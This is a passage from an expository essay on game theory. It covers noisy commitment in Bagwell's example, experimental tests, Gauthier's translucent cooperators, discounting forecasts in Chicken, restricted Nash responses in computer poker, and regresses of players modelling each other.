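Bagwell's example also has mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that his conclusion depends on ignoring them. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, every game of this kind has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the leader's preferred one as the noise vanishes.

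In this equilibrium of Bagwell's example, the leader expands with probability 1 − ε. The follower always yields if the signal indicates expansion. If the signal indicates that she held steady, he yields with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

Suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time. The leader then expands 99% of the time, and the follower yields 49% of the time after a signal that she held steady. Such a signal is equally likely to be false (0.99 × 0.01) or true (0.01 × 0.99), so the follower has no reason to prefer either reply. Overall, he yields 99.5% of the time if she expands and 49.5% of the time if she doesn't. This difference of 50 percentage points makes her indifferent between expanding and holding steady.

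The signal is worth the follower's attention because the leader sometimes fails to expand. If she always expanded, he would dismiss any signal that she had not expanded.

Turocy used a computer program to find all the equilibria for a 99% accurate signal. Besides the pure equilibrium and this "high-commitment" one, there is a "low-commitment" equilibrium in which the leader expands only 1% of the time. The table shows the leader's average payoff for several levels of noise.

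| Error rate | Expanding, against the machine | Holding steady, against the machine | High-commitment equilibrium | Low-commitment equilibrium | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.98 | 4.02 | 4.99 | 4.01 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.80 | 4.20 | 4.88 | 4.13 | 4 |
| 20% | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 30% | 4.40 | 4.60 | none | none | 4 |

The high-commitment equilibrium disappears when the error rate rises above 25%, the same threshold as for the machine. A follower can't respond to the leader's act more strongly than by always following the signal. If even that isn't enough to make expanding worthwhile, she should hold steady whatever his strategy is. (If the signal is wrong more than 75% of the time, the equilibrium returns, because the follower can read the signal backwards.)

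Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for games with more players. Unless the payoffs are specially chosen, players facing slight noise can still reach an outcome close to at least one of those that careful players could reach without noise.

Van Damme and Hurkens therefore refute the claim that any noise must destroy the advantage of moving first. It is less clear why players would end up in the high-commitment equilibrium. The leader has to hold steady exactly as often as the signal errs, although she would do equally well with any other proportion. In the pure equilibrium, by contrast, each player would lose by switching strategies. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing among equilibria selects the high-commitment one, but players who don't accept that theory may expect something else.

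### Mistakes and the cost of looking

Mistakes by the leader can restore her advantage. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, mention a 1996 result by Adolph, who assumed that the leader sometimes fails to carry out her choice and that the signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose a leader who means to expand fails to do so 2% of the time, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If the signal indicates that she held steady, there is about a 67% chance that she did. The follower should believe it, so the leader has good reason to try to expand. In general, he should believe such a signal if her mistakes are more common than errors in the signal.

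*The Fragility of Commitment* studies games in which the follower must pay a little to observe the leader, and finds that equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he couldn't observe her at all. A follower who is already certain what the leader did has no reason to pay to check, which resembles Bagwell's reasoning. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

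### Testing the result on students

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a game for money. Expanding cost the leader 1.60 German marks, whatever the follower did, and the leader earned 3.20 marks more if the follower yielded. The follower earned 1.60 marks more by giving the best reply, whichever act the leader chose. These payoff differences were in the same proportions as in Bagwell's example, so the game has the same equilibria.

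In the versions with noise, the leader wrote her choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from the 100 in an urn determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower wrote his decision on the sealed envelope and learned the leader's real choice only afterwards. Players kept the same role throughout but met a different partner in every round.

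| Version | Leaders who expanded in the first round | Leaders who expanded in the last round | High-commitment prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 100% |
| 1% noise, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 99% |
| 10% noise, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 90% |
| 10% noise, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 90% |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader expands if there is any noise. With 10% noise, most leaders did hold steady in the first round, but they learned to expand. By the end, more leaders were expanding with 1% noise than with none. Huck and Müller suspect that players in the version without noise got bored and tried something different, since only three of the 23 choices to hold steady in that version followed a bad experience with expanding.

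These results are strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction for experienced players. Huck and Müller also report that the leaders' choices in the last round are statistically consistent with the high-commitment equilibrium, but the followers' choices support it less well. In that equilibrium, followers yield after 49% of signals that the leader held steady if there is 1% noise, and after 37.5% if there is 10% noise. Over all the rounds with noise, followers yielded after only 14 of 102 such signals, so they behaved more like the machine.

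Following the signal was also sensible, given how the leaders played. In the 1% version, leaders held steady in 17% of their choices, so a signal that a leader had done so was nearly always correct. Followers were uncertain enough about the leaders' choices for the signals to be useful, so the experiment can't show whether they would have dismissed a signal if leaders had expanded almost every time.

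Oechssler and Schlag give a theoretical reason to doubt that learning always restores the advantage. In their models, populations gradually adopt more successful strategies, and all but one of the learning processes could end in the pure equilibrium. The exception assumes infinitely many players who constantly move towards the best reply to everyone's current behaviour, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

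In a finite population where players rarely experiment at random, the pure equilibrium prevails in the long run if there are more than 1/ε players, or more than ten with 10% noise. Huck and Müller's sessions had 11 or 20 players in each role, and play moved away from that equilibrium, but the sessions lasted at most ten rounds, too few to test a prediction about the very long run.

### Learning a commitment from past behaviour

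A leader can also commit to a probability, as when a security service decides how often to guard each of several targets. This can be better than committing to a fixed act. In Bagwell's game, if the follower knows that the leader expands exactly half the time, he is indifferent between his replies. If he then yields, she averages 5.5, compared with 5 if she always expands.

The follower may know only what he has seen the leader do before. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) considers a follower who sees a limited number of the leader's past choices and gives the best reply to the frequencies he has observed. It proves that if the best commitment is random and the players' interests aren't directly opposed, even a tiny amount of uncertainty usually undermines that commitment.

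For example, suppose the leader expands half the time and the follower has seen 101 of her choices. There is a 50% chance that expansions are in the minority, in which case he will hold steady. Her average payoff falls to 4.5, less than she would get by always expanding.

Muthukumar and Sahai recommend leaving a safety margin. If the leader expands 60% of the time, the follower will see mostly expansions in about 98% of cases, and her payoff will average about 5.36. If he sees only 11 choices, she needs a larger margin, but she still averages about 5.18 if she expands 80% of the time. As the number of observations grows, the margin can shrink and her payoff approaches 5.5.

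The leader keeps her advantage here because the follower doesn't question what he sees. Muthukumar and Sahai assume that both players believe in the commitment and that the follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs. He therefore can't reason, as Bagwell's follower does, about what she would gain by acting differently this time.

When the players' interests are directly opposed, limited observation by the follower can even help the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, she chooses between two acts with equal probability, which guarantees her an average of 0.5 against a fully informed follower. A follower who has seen only one choice assumes that she always acts that way. His reply gives her an average of 1 if he saw the first act and 0.5 if he saw the second, so she averages 0.75 overall. However, Muthukumar and Sahai show that a leader can gain only a limited amount from being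 misread.

Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, studied how much less a leader earns when a follower has to infer her strategy instead of knowing it. For several kinds of game, they proved an upper limit on this loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the limit takes four times as many interactions. The limit is also lower for less random strategies, and a leader who always does the same thing loses nothing after the first interaction. In a simulated driving experiment with human participants, an autonomous car did better with less random strategies, although more random ones would have done better against people who knew the car's exact probabilities.

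### When players aren't sure who can see what

The players in Bagwell's game know how often the signal is wrong. *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) studies players who may be unsure whether anyone can see their acts at all, or what the other player believes about this.

Their main example amounts to a choice between three meeting places. If Ann and Bob meet at the first, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2. At the second, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 4, and at the third, each gets 1. If they go to different places, both get nothing. Meeting at any of the three is an equilibrium, so they can't work out where to go from the payoffs alone.

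Suppose neither Ann nor Bob can see the other's choice, and both know this, but Bob thinks Ann believes it is common knowledge that he will see where she goes. He then expects her to go to her favourite place and count on him to follow, so he goes there too. If Ann knows that Bob thinks this, she also goes there. The argument can continue through any number of further steps, so even if Ann and Bob agree through many levels of belief that neither can see the other's choice, a contrary suspicion at some remote level will still determine where they meet.

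Penta and Zuazo-Garin asked which predictions survive all such doubts, assuming that both players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on without end. They found that:

- If both players might be visible, neither Ann's favourite place nor Bob's is certain to be chosen, but no doubt of this kind can make the third place the only reasonable choice.
- If it is common knowledge that Ann moves first and can't see Bob's choice, they will almost always meet at her favourite place, even if he can't see her choice either.
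- If the players' interests are directly opposed, each chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed result.
- In games where both players' interests coincide, they almost always coordinate on the best outcome for both.

Doubts about payoffs are more damaging. According to Penta and Zuazo-Garin, earlier work by Weinstein and Yildiz implies that suitable doubts about what the other player wants could make any of the three places the only reasonable choice.

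The second finding resembles what people do. Penta and Zuazo-Garin quote the economist David Kreps, who found that students playing a similar game settled on the first mover's preferred equilibrium more than 70% of the time, even though the other player couldn't see the first move. They claim only that people may behave as if they followed a long chain of reasoning about beliefs, not that the students actually did.

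The same chain doesn't restore the advantage in Bagwell's game. Suppose the follower yields because he thinks the leader believes he will see her choice. If she knows that he will yield without seeing it, she should hold steady and get 6, and a follower who anticipates this should hold steady too. Ann's advantage is sturdier because once Bob goes to her favourite place, she wants to be there as well. Moving first can thus decide between outcomes that both players would stick to, even if nobody sees the move. (If both can try to move first, they may race to commit.)

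### Translucent people

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier considered people who can partly see one another's dispositions. A disposition resembles the policies that UDT compares, since it determines how someone will respond in many situations. Gauthier called people "transparent" if others can always see their disposition, "opaque" if others never can, and "translucent" if they are in between.

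He compared two dispositions. A conditional cooperator cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even if she could get more by defecting. A straightforward maximiser does whatever gets him the most on each occasion, so he defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a maximiser mistakes him for a fellow cooperator with probability q and cooperates while he defects. Otherwise, both defect.

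With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a conditional cooperator averages 1 + 2 × r × p − (1 − r) × q. The first term is the payoff for mutual defection, the second is her gain from successful cooperation and the third is her loss from exploitation. A maximiser averages 1 + 4 × r × q, since he gains 4 whenever he exploits someone. The cooperative disposition does better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

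| Share of conditional cooperators | Recognition must be likelier than exploitation by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

Suppose cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and maximisers fool them 20% of the time. The first rate is four times the second, so the cooperative disposition does better than maximising if more than a fifth of the population has it. With rates of 60% and 30%, it never does better, however many others have it.

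Gauthier also argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. A defender of CDT can accept his calculation but reject this claim, just as she can approve of being someone who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without approving of the payment.

The calculation also treats p and q as fixed, as if the other player responded mechanically. A strategic player would weigh her impression of a stranger against how common conditional cooperators are. If only 5% of people are conditional cooperators and she judges 90% of each type correctly, then only 32% of those who look trustworthy are conditional cooperators. Cooperating with someone who looks trustworthy is worth at most 3 × 0.32, or 0.96, which is less than the 1 she would get if both defected. She should therefore trust nobody, and p falls to zero.

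A different problem arises if nearly everyone cooperates, because checking strangers may then seem a waste of effort, as observing the leader does to a follower who is already sure what she did. If people stop checking and cooperate with everyone, p and q both rise to 1 and their ratio is below 2. Maximisers then do better and become more common until checking is worthwhile again. The population may settle with some maximisers remaining, much as the leader must sometimes fail to expand in the high-commitment equilibrium.

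## Discounting confidence in a predicted choice

People who sometimes misjudge strangers, like those in Gauthier's population, still have to decide whom to trust. They can respond by relying less on each judgement. Someone who thinks a stranger is 90% likely to cooperate might remember how often she has been wrong and act as if the probability were only 70%.

Discounting a forecast in this way means mixing it with a fallback assumption. Let q be the probability she forecasts for the other player's choice, f the probability on the fallback assumption, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. She then acts on

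λ × q + (1 − λ) × f.

If λ is 1, she trusts the forecast completely, and if λ is 0, she ignores it. She also has to choose the fallback, and there are at least three candidates:

- **An even chance:** the other player is equally likely to do either thing.
- **The worst case:** the other player does whatever is worst for the agent.
- **An exploiter:** the other player knows the agent's strategy and makes the reply that is best for himself.

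### Discounting in Chicken

Suppose the agent forecasts that the other driver in Chicken will swerve with probability 0.9. With the payoffs from the first section, daring has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, and swerving has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8. Daring is better whenever the probability that the other driver swerves is above 1/2.

| Fallback | Probability that he swerves, after discounting | When she should dare |
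|---|---|---|
| Even chance | 0.5 + 0.4λ | whenever λ is above 0 |
| Worst case: he dares | 0.9λ | when λ is above 5/9 |
| Exploiter | 1 − 0.1λ if she dares, 0.9λ if she swerves | when λ is above 5/9; below that, either act can be best |

If she discounts towards an even chance, she should still dare even if she puts only 1% of the weight on her forecast. If she discounts towards the worst case, she should swerve once that weight, λ, falls below 5/9 (about 0.56). Two agents with the same forecast and the same doubts about it can therefore get opposite advice if they choose different fallbacks.

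The exploiter is less of a threat than the worst case because he doesn't want to crash either. Daring is ratifiable against him at every λ. When λ is below 5/9, swerving is ratifiable too, so discounting doesn't settle what she should do.

An even chance is harmless here only because the break-even probability is exactly 1/2. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) uses a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 10 points in a crash and the other outcomes are worth between −1 and 1. Daring is then the better choice only if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. An agent who forecasts a 95% chance of swerving should stop daring when λ falls below about 0.89 if her fallback is an even chance, or below about 0.95 if it is the worst case. In general, discounting can change the advice only if the fallback is on the other side of the break-even probability from the forecast.

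Ganzfried proposes treating the other player as rational with some probability and otherwise as choosing whatever is worst for the agent. In his version of Chicken, the agent should always swerve if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other driver will choose what is worst for her. Ganzfried points out that such a driver needn't be crazy, since he might value the outcomes differently from how she supposes or be playing his part in a different equilibrium.

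### Reasons to discount

People tend to be too sure of their predictions about each other. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which participants predicted which of two responses a particular person would choose, for example to a hypothetical dilemma. The participants were right considerably less often than they expected, even when predicting their roommates' responses. They were generally overconfident when they felt very sure, and most likely to be overconfident when they predicted something that few people do.

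*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports that people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a series of experiments where they predicted their own and others' behaviour, though it adds that people are not always overconfident. If predictions made with 90% confidence come true 75% to 80% of the time, the agent should still dare with the first section's payoffs, but not with Ganzfried's.

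This evidence supports moving a forecast towards the base rate (here, how often drivers in general swerve), but not towards the worst case. If an agent has overestimated the chance that a driver will swerve, it does not follow that the driver is trying to hit her.

The case for a more pessimistic fallback is that the model behind the forecast may be wrong in ways she can't estimate. Swerving in Chicken guarantees her at least 1 point, while daring may leave her with nothing. If she puts half the weight on the worst case, she swerves, which by her forecast earns her 0.8 points less on average than daring. That loss may be reasonable if she has very little evidence for the forecast.

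One objection to this discount is that it counts the same doubt twice. If 0.9 already reflects everything she knows, including how often her forecasts fail, she has no reason to lower it again. A defender of caution can reply that her evidence may not support any single probability. She might then prefer an act that does reasonably well across all the plausible probabilities, as long as its expected payoff on her best guess is close to that of the best alternative. But if she has a good record of her past forecasts, she can use it to correct the probability and doesn't need a pessimistic fallback.

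Small errors in a forecast also do limited damage. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes this point about a player who best responds to a slightly mistaken model of an opponent. In Chicken, an agent might dare because she thinks the other driver is 52% likely to swerve. If the true figure is 48%, she loses only 0.04 points on average.

Adjusting the forecast is enough when the other party's choice doesn't depend on any model of the agent, such as when a driver always swerves out of habit or a poker program plays the same way against everybody. If the agent's choice also gives no evidence about the other party's, all four decision theories use the same probability and give the same advice. But if the other party is trying to predict the agent, his choice may depend on how she reasons, including how cautious she is, and a single probability no longer describes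 it.

### Restricted Nash responses

Computer poker researchers have studied how to balance trust in a forecast against the danger of being exploited. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) imagine a player who has a model of an old version of an opponent's program. She expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way, but doesn't know how it will play the rest.

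Their solution, the restricted Nash response, treats her uncertainty as a modified game. At the start of each hand, a chance event that she can't see determines whether her opponent has to follow the model, which happens with probability p, or is free to play as he likes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the free opponent as rational and aware of what she believes. Her strategy in an equilibrium of this game is the restricted Nash response to the model. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

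Here p corresponds to λ, and the fallback is an exploiter. Two-player poker is zero-sum (one player wins what the other loses), so the exploiter's best reply is also the worst case for the agent.

Matching pennies is a simpler zero-sum game. Each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins a dollar if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Suppose she models the opponent as showing heads 90% of the time. If p is above 5/9, she should always show heads. She then wins 80 cents a round on average if the model is correct, but loses a dollar every round to an opponent who has worked out her strategy. If p is below 5/9, she should show each side half the time, which averages zero whatever the opponent does.

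Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy of equal or lower exploitability wins more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. A strategy's exploitability is how much more the strongest possible opponent can win from it than from perfect equilibrium play. Any strategy that is no more exploitable than the restricted response does at least as well against the free opponent. If it also won more against the model, it would do better against the mixture of the two, which is impossible because the restricted response is already a best reply to that mixture.

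### What happened at the poker table

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They recorded seven programs playing, typically for about five million hands each, and built a model of each program. They then computed a full best response and a restricted Nash response to each model, choosing p so that the restricted response's exploitability was about 100.

The table gives results for four of the models. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. The averages cover all seven programs and a program that plays close to equilibrium.

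| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average | Near-equilibrium program: against that program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

Best responses won the most against the programs they were designed to beat, but usually did badly against others. The best response to A60 lost to every other opponent, by an average of 472, while the restricted response to A60 won an average of 7 against them.

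The near-equilibrium program, which used no model, averaged 51 against them. Discounting therefore prevented most of the damage from using the wrong model, but using no model was still better. The method is worthwhile when the opponent is likely to roughly resemble the model. In a further test, a program that chose among four restricted responses as it played won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two opponents that none of its models described. A version that chose among best responses did poorly.

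Johanson and colleagues greatly reduced a response's exploitability by moving p slightly below 1, and the response still won almost as much against the model.

This depends on mixing the assumptions about the opponent before computing a strategy. A player could instead compute a best response and an equilibrium strategy, then toss a coin before each hand to decide which to use. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compared the two approaches in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, giving the model half the weight in each case. The coin-toss strategies had an exploitability of up to 2.04 chips per hand, compared with about 0.15 for strategies computed from mixed assumptions. Average gains against the opponents were similar.

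Li and Huang's own program raises p only after it has enough evidence that an opponent departs from equilibrium play. Before using a new strategy, it calculates how much the strongest opponent could win against that strategy, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. This protects against an opponent who plays badly at first to mislead the program. In a test against such an opponent, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the limit lost 1.25.

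This protection also makes the program miss opportunities. Among 12 opponents with slight weaknesses spread over many situations, it found enough evidence to act against only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

### One confidence figure for every situation

A single p implies that the model is equally reliable everywhere. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed that this is a serious weakness, because a model based on observation may be good for common situations and useless for rare ones. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the restricted responses both more exploitable and less successful against the actual opponent.

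Their remedy is to give each situation its own weight, which depends on n, the number of times they have seen the opponent act in it. One version uses

n / (s + n),

where s is a constant. The weight is zero in a situation they have never observed, so there the agent simply prepares for the worst. With weights of this kind, extra trust in the model no longer backfired, and even small samples did little harm.

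Johanson and Bowling also show that an agent who uses this formula chooses the strategy that does best in the worst case over a set of prior beliefs, each of which carries the weight of at most s observations.

In Chicken, suppose the forecast of 0.9 comes from seeing the other driver swerve in 9 of 10 encounters. The most pessimistic belief with s = 8 is equivalent to adding eight encounters in which he dared. He would then have swerved in 9 of 18, the break-even probability, and the formula gives a weight of 10/18, or 5/9. The agent should dare unless she takes seriously a prior suspicion equivalent to more than eight observations. A number of observations is easier to judge than λ alone, although someone still has to choose s.

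### Guarding against the worst hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice under uncertainty, applies the same caution more generally. An agent may assign probabilities to some hypotheses and treat others as possible without saying how likely they are. Like the cautious buyer in the adversarial offer, she judges each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two options. In "risky" worlds, the option that usually scored higher could also lose the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a conventional agent that had estimated the risk at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A conventional agent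 with the correct estimate did as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically earned about 40 points less than the best policy, while a conventional agent with the right estimate earned only 0.4 less. Preparing for the worst therefore helped only when the conventional agent's estimate was badly wrong.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one at a predictor accuracy of 0.55, the usual break-even point for those prizes. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had no range of hypotheses to guard against. The experiment confirms that the agent can compare policies when a predictor responds to them, as UDT requires, but it does not show that worst-case caution helps when the predictor's accuracy is unknown.

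Suppose the agent knew only that the predictor's accuracy was between 50% and 90%. Always one-boxing would guarantee an average of at least $5, and always two-boxing at least $2. Tossing a fair coin would guarantee an average of $5.50, because the predictor would then forecast one-boxing half the time whatever her accuracy. An agent following the worst-case rule would therefore toss the coin, assuming the predictor doesn't punish people for using one.

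With the usual prizes, the coin guarantees $500,500 and one-boxing guarantees $500,000. If the predictor turned out to be 90% accurate, the coin would earn almost $400,000 less than one-boxing. Most people would think it far too cautious to give up that much to protect $500.

### Errors that depend on the person predicted

Aryal and colleagues' formula discounts a perfect forecast towards an even chance. For example, it treats a predictor with 90% accuracy as one who predicts perfectly 80% of the time and tosses a coin the other 20%.

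Chris_Leong (2018) objects in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* that such a description will usually be implausible, because a predictor won't predict every decision-making algorithm equally well. He adds that even someone who knows an agent's source code perfectly is unlikely to know exactly what the agent is observing.

Suppose a predictor is right about 95% of people who choose at once and 60% of people who calculate first, whichever boxes they take. If 80% of people choose at once, the predictor's overall accuracy is 88%. With prizes of $1 and $3, taking one box pays more on average only if the accuracy is above about 67%. A follower of EDT who calculates first and relies on the overall figure will take one box, expecting $2.64. Because the predictor is right about only 60% of people who calculate first, she will average $1.80, and she would average $2.20 by taking both.

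She could reach the right answer by discounting the 88% heavily towards an even chance, but someone who chose at once would be wrong to do the same, because the predictor's overall record understates her accuracy with him. No single value of λ suits them both. Johanson and Bowling found the same problem with a single p in poker, except that there the accuracy varied between situations instead of between people.

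The simple description is correct if the errors have nothing to do with the agent, like those of the simulator's careless assistant. Using it also doesn't change the advice here if the boxes hold the usual prizes, since 60% and 88% are both well above the break-even accuracy.

Where the difference matters, how the agent decides affects which figure applies to her. If she responds to doubts about the predictor by calculating more carefully, she may become one of the people it predicts least accurately.

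## Modelling how the other player models oneself

Suppose an agent has played Chicken many times and always swerved, while 90% of the drivers she met dared. She forecasts a 90% chance that the next driver will dare. With the payoffs used so far, daring is better only if he is more than 50% likely to swerve, so she should swerve again.

Discounting the forecast doesn't change this. If she gives it a weight of λ and mixes it with an even chance, the probability that he swerves is 0.5 − 0.4λ, which is below one half whenever λ is above zero. Replacing the even chance with a lower probability that he swerves only strengthens her case for swerving.

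But those drivers may have dared because they expected her to swerve. If so, her forecast describes what happens to someone who swerves, and she can learn almost nothing from it about what would happen if she dared. To find that out, she has to work out how the other drivers predict her.

### Chicken against a driver who responds

Suppose the other driver predicts her choice correctly with probability p, whichever choice she makes, and then makes the best reply to his prediction. He swerves if he expects her to dare, and dares if he expects her to swerve. A share w of drivers dare whatever they expect her to do, and she can't tell which kind she is facing.

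If she dares, she gets 4 from a responsive driver who predicts her correctly and nothing otherwise, so she expects (1 − w) × 4p. If she swerves, a responsive driver leaves her with 1 if he is right and 3 if he is wrong, and a driver who dares regardless leaves her with 1. She then expects (1 − w) × (3 − 2p) + w. Daring is better if

w < (6p − 3) / (6p − 2).

The agent's record is what she should expect if every driver is responsive and p is 0.9, because nine in ten would predict that she will swerve, and so would dare. She would then average 1.2 points by swerving and 3.6 by daring. Her forecast was accurate, but acting on it would earn her an average of 2.4 points less per game than daring.

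| Accuracy of responsive drivers | Daring is better if w is below | The same, if a crash is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.375 | never better |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | never better |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

If a crash is worth −10, p must exceed 0.8125 before she should dare, even if w is zero. A responsive driver who wrongly expects her to swerve is as dangerous as one who always dares.

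Followers of EDT and UDT can use these figures unchanged, and so can followers of FDT if the prediction depends on their decision procedure.

A follower of CDT treats the prediction as fixed. If she is sure that she will swerve, the other driver has probably foreseen it, so swerving is ratifiable at every p above one half. Daring is ratifiable only if the other driver swerves more than half the time when he meets a darer, which at 90% accuracy requires w to be below 0.44. If w is between 0.44 and 0.71, people who dare do better on average than people who swerve, but CDT allows only swerving. CDT would still advise her to bind herself to dare if she could do so before the other driver made his prediction.

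The agent also can't treat w, the share of drivers who dare whatever they expect the other driver to do, as fixed. Any driver who does this calculation and resolves to dare regardless joins that share. If this raises w from 20% to 80%, the payoff from daring at 90% accuracy falls from 2.88 to 0.72, below the payoff from swerving, which stays at 1.04.

### A mixed population

The same issue arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players follow different decision theories. Suppose a share x of players are updateless and the rest follow CDT. Strangers meet in pairs, and neither can tell which theory the other follows. The CDT players always defect. The updateless players reason alike from the same starting beliefs, so they all adopt the same policy.

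If that policy is to cooperate, an updateless player gets 3 when she meets another one and nothing when she meets a causal player, so she averages 3x. If the policy is to defect, everybody gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better for updateless players if x is above 1/3.

The causal players do better still. As long as the updateless players cooperate, a causal player averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, where x is the updateless share of the population. If that share is 99%, a causal player averages 4.96 and an updateless player averages 2.97.

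An updateless player can't get the 4.96 by defecting, because the other updateless players would defect too and she would get 1. If she treated the stranger's 99% chance of cooperating as a fixed forecast, she would defect no matter how far she lowered that estimate. The causal player can treat the chance as fixed because the updateless players' choices don't depend on his.

Cooperating can be better even if their choices don't match perfectly. Suppose two updateless players make the same choice with probability a, whichever choice one of them makes. Cooperating is then better if x exceeds 1 / (7a − 4). The threshold is 0.43 if a is 0.9 and 0.63 if a is 0.8. When a falls to 5/7, the game's usual break-even accuracy, cooperating is no longer better even if everyone is updateless.

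If players copied whichever type earned more, the updateless share would shrink until it fell below a third, and then nobody would cooperate. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the general point that a theory may maximise expected value by its own probabilities without helping its followers gain more resources. A commenter objected that causal agents would commit in advance to behave like updateless ones wherever this paid, which looks like selection for updatelessness. DiGiovanni answered that selection favours agents whom others observe and treat better as a result, not agents who merely act as if they had been observed.

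DiGiovanni seems right about this population, because the players can't recognise each other's type. If they could, as Gauthier's translucent people partly can, the updateless players could cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.

Causal players can cooperate too if they act through programs that read each other's code. DiGiovanni cites a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A causal player who expects to meet this program has good reason to submit the same one, since any other would cause the opponent to defect.

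### The regress of models

An agent can easily check whether another player's code exactly matches her own, but predicting a different player who is also predicting her is much harder. To predict him, she needs a model of how he predicts her, which must include his model of how she predicts him, and so on. If each player tries to simulate the other in full, each simulation starts another and neither player ever reaches a decision.

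An agent also lacks the room for a complete model of herself, or of an opponent who contains such a model. According to a discussion on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent must handle all the hypotheses she works with, so they have to be simpler than she is.

One way to stop the regress is to fix its depth. Suppose a player of depth 0 swerves without thinking about the other player. A player of depth 1 assumes she is facing a player of depth 0 and makes the best reply, a player of depth 2 assumes she is facing a player of depth 1, and so on.

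| Depth | Expects the other driver to | Chooses to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no forecast) | swerve |
| 1 | swerve | dare |
| 2 | dare | swerve |
| 3 | swerve | dare |

Each further step of reasoning reverses the advice, so a small error about the other driver's depth can be as bad as having no model. A depth-3 player gets 4 against the depth-2 opponent she expects, but crashes if he is really at depth 1 or depth 3. A player who thinks further ahead than her opponent can still get less than he does. For example, a depth-2 player correctly predicts that a depth-1 opponent will dare, so she swerves and gets 1 while he gets 4.

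The advice in the table also depends on what a player of depth 0 is assumed to do. If that player dares, all the advice is reversed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this assumption doesn't matter, because players at every depth above 0 defect.

The regress can also end at random. DiGiovanni mentions recursive programs as another way for causal players to cooperate. Such a program might cooperate immediately with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulate the other player's program and copy its choice. If two copies of this program played each other, they would run about 100 levels of simulation on average before a simulated copy cooperated immediately, and each level above would then copy that choice. Against a program that always defects, the program would cooperate only 1% of the time.

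Game theorists usually avoid the regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player predicts the other correctly. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver dares half the time and gets an average payoff of 2. Two drivers who know this can still crash, because each may expect the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

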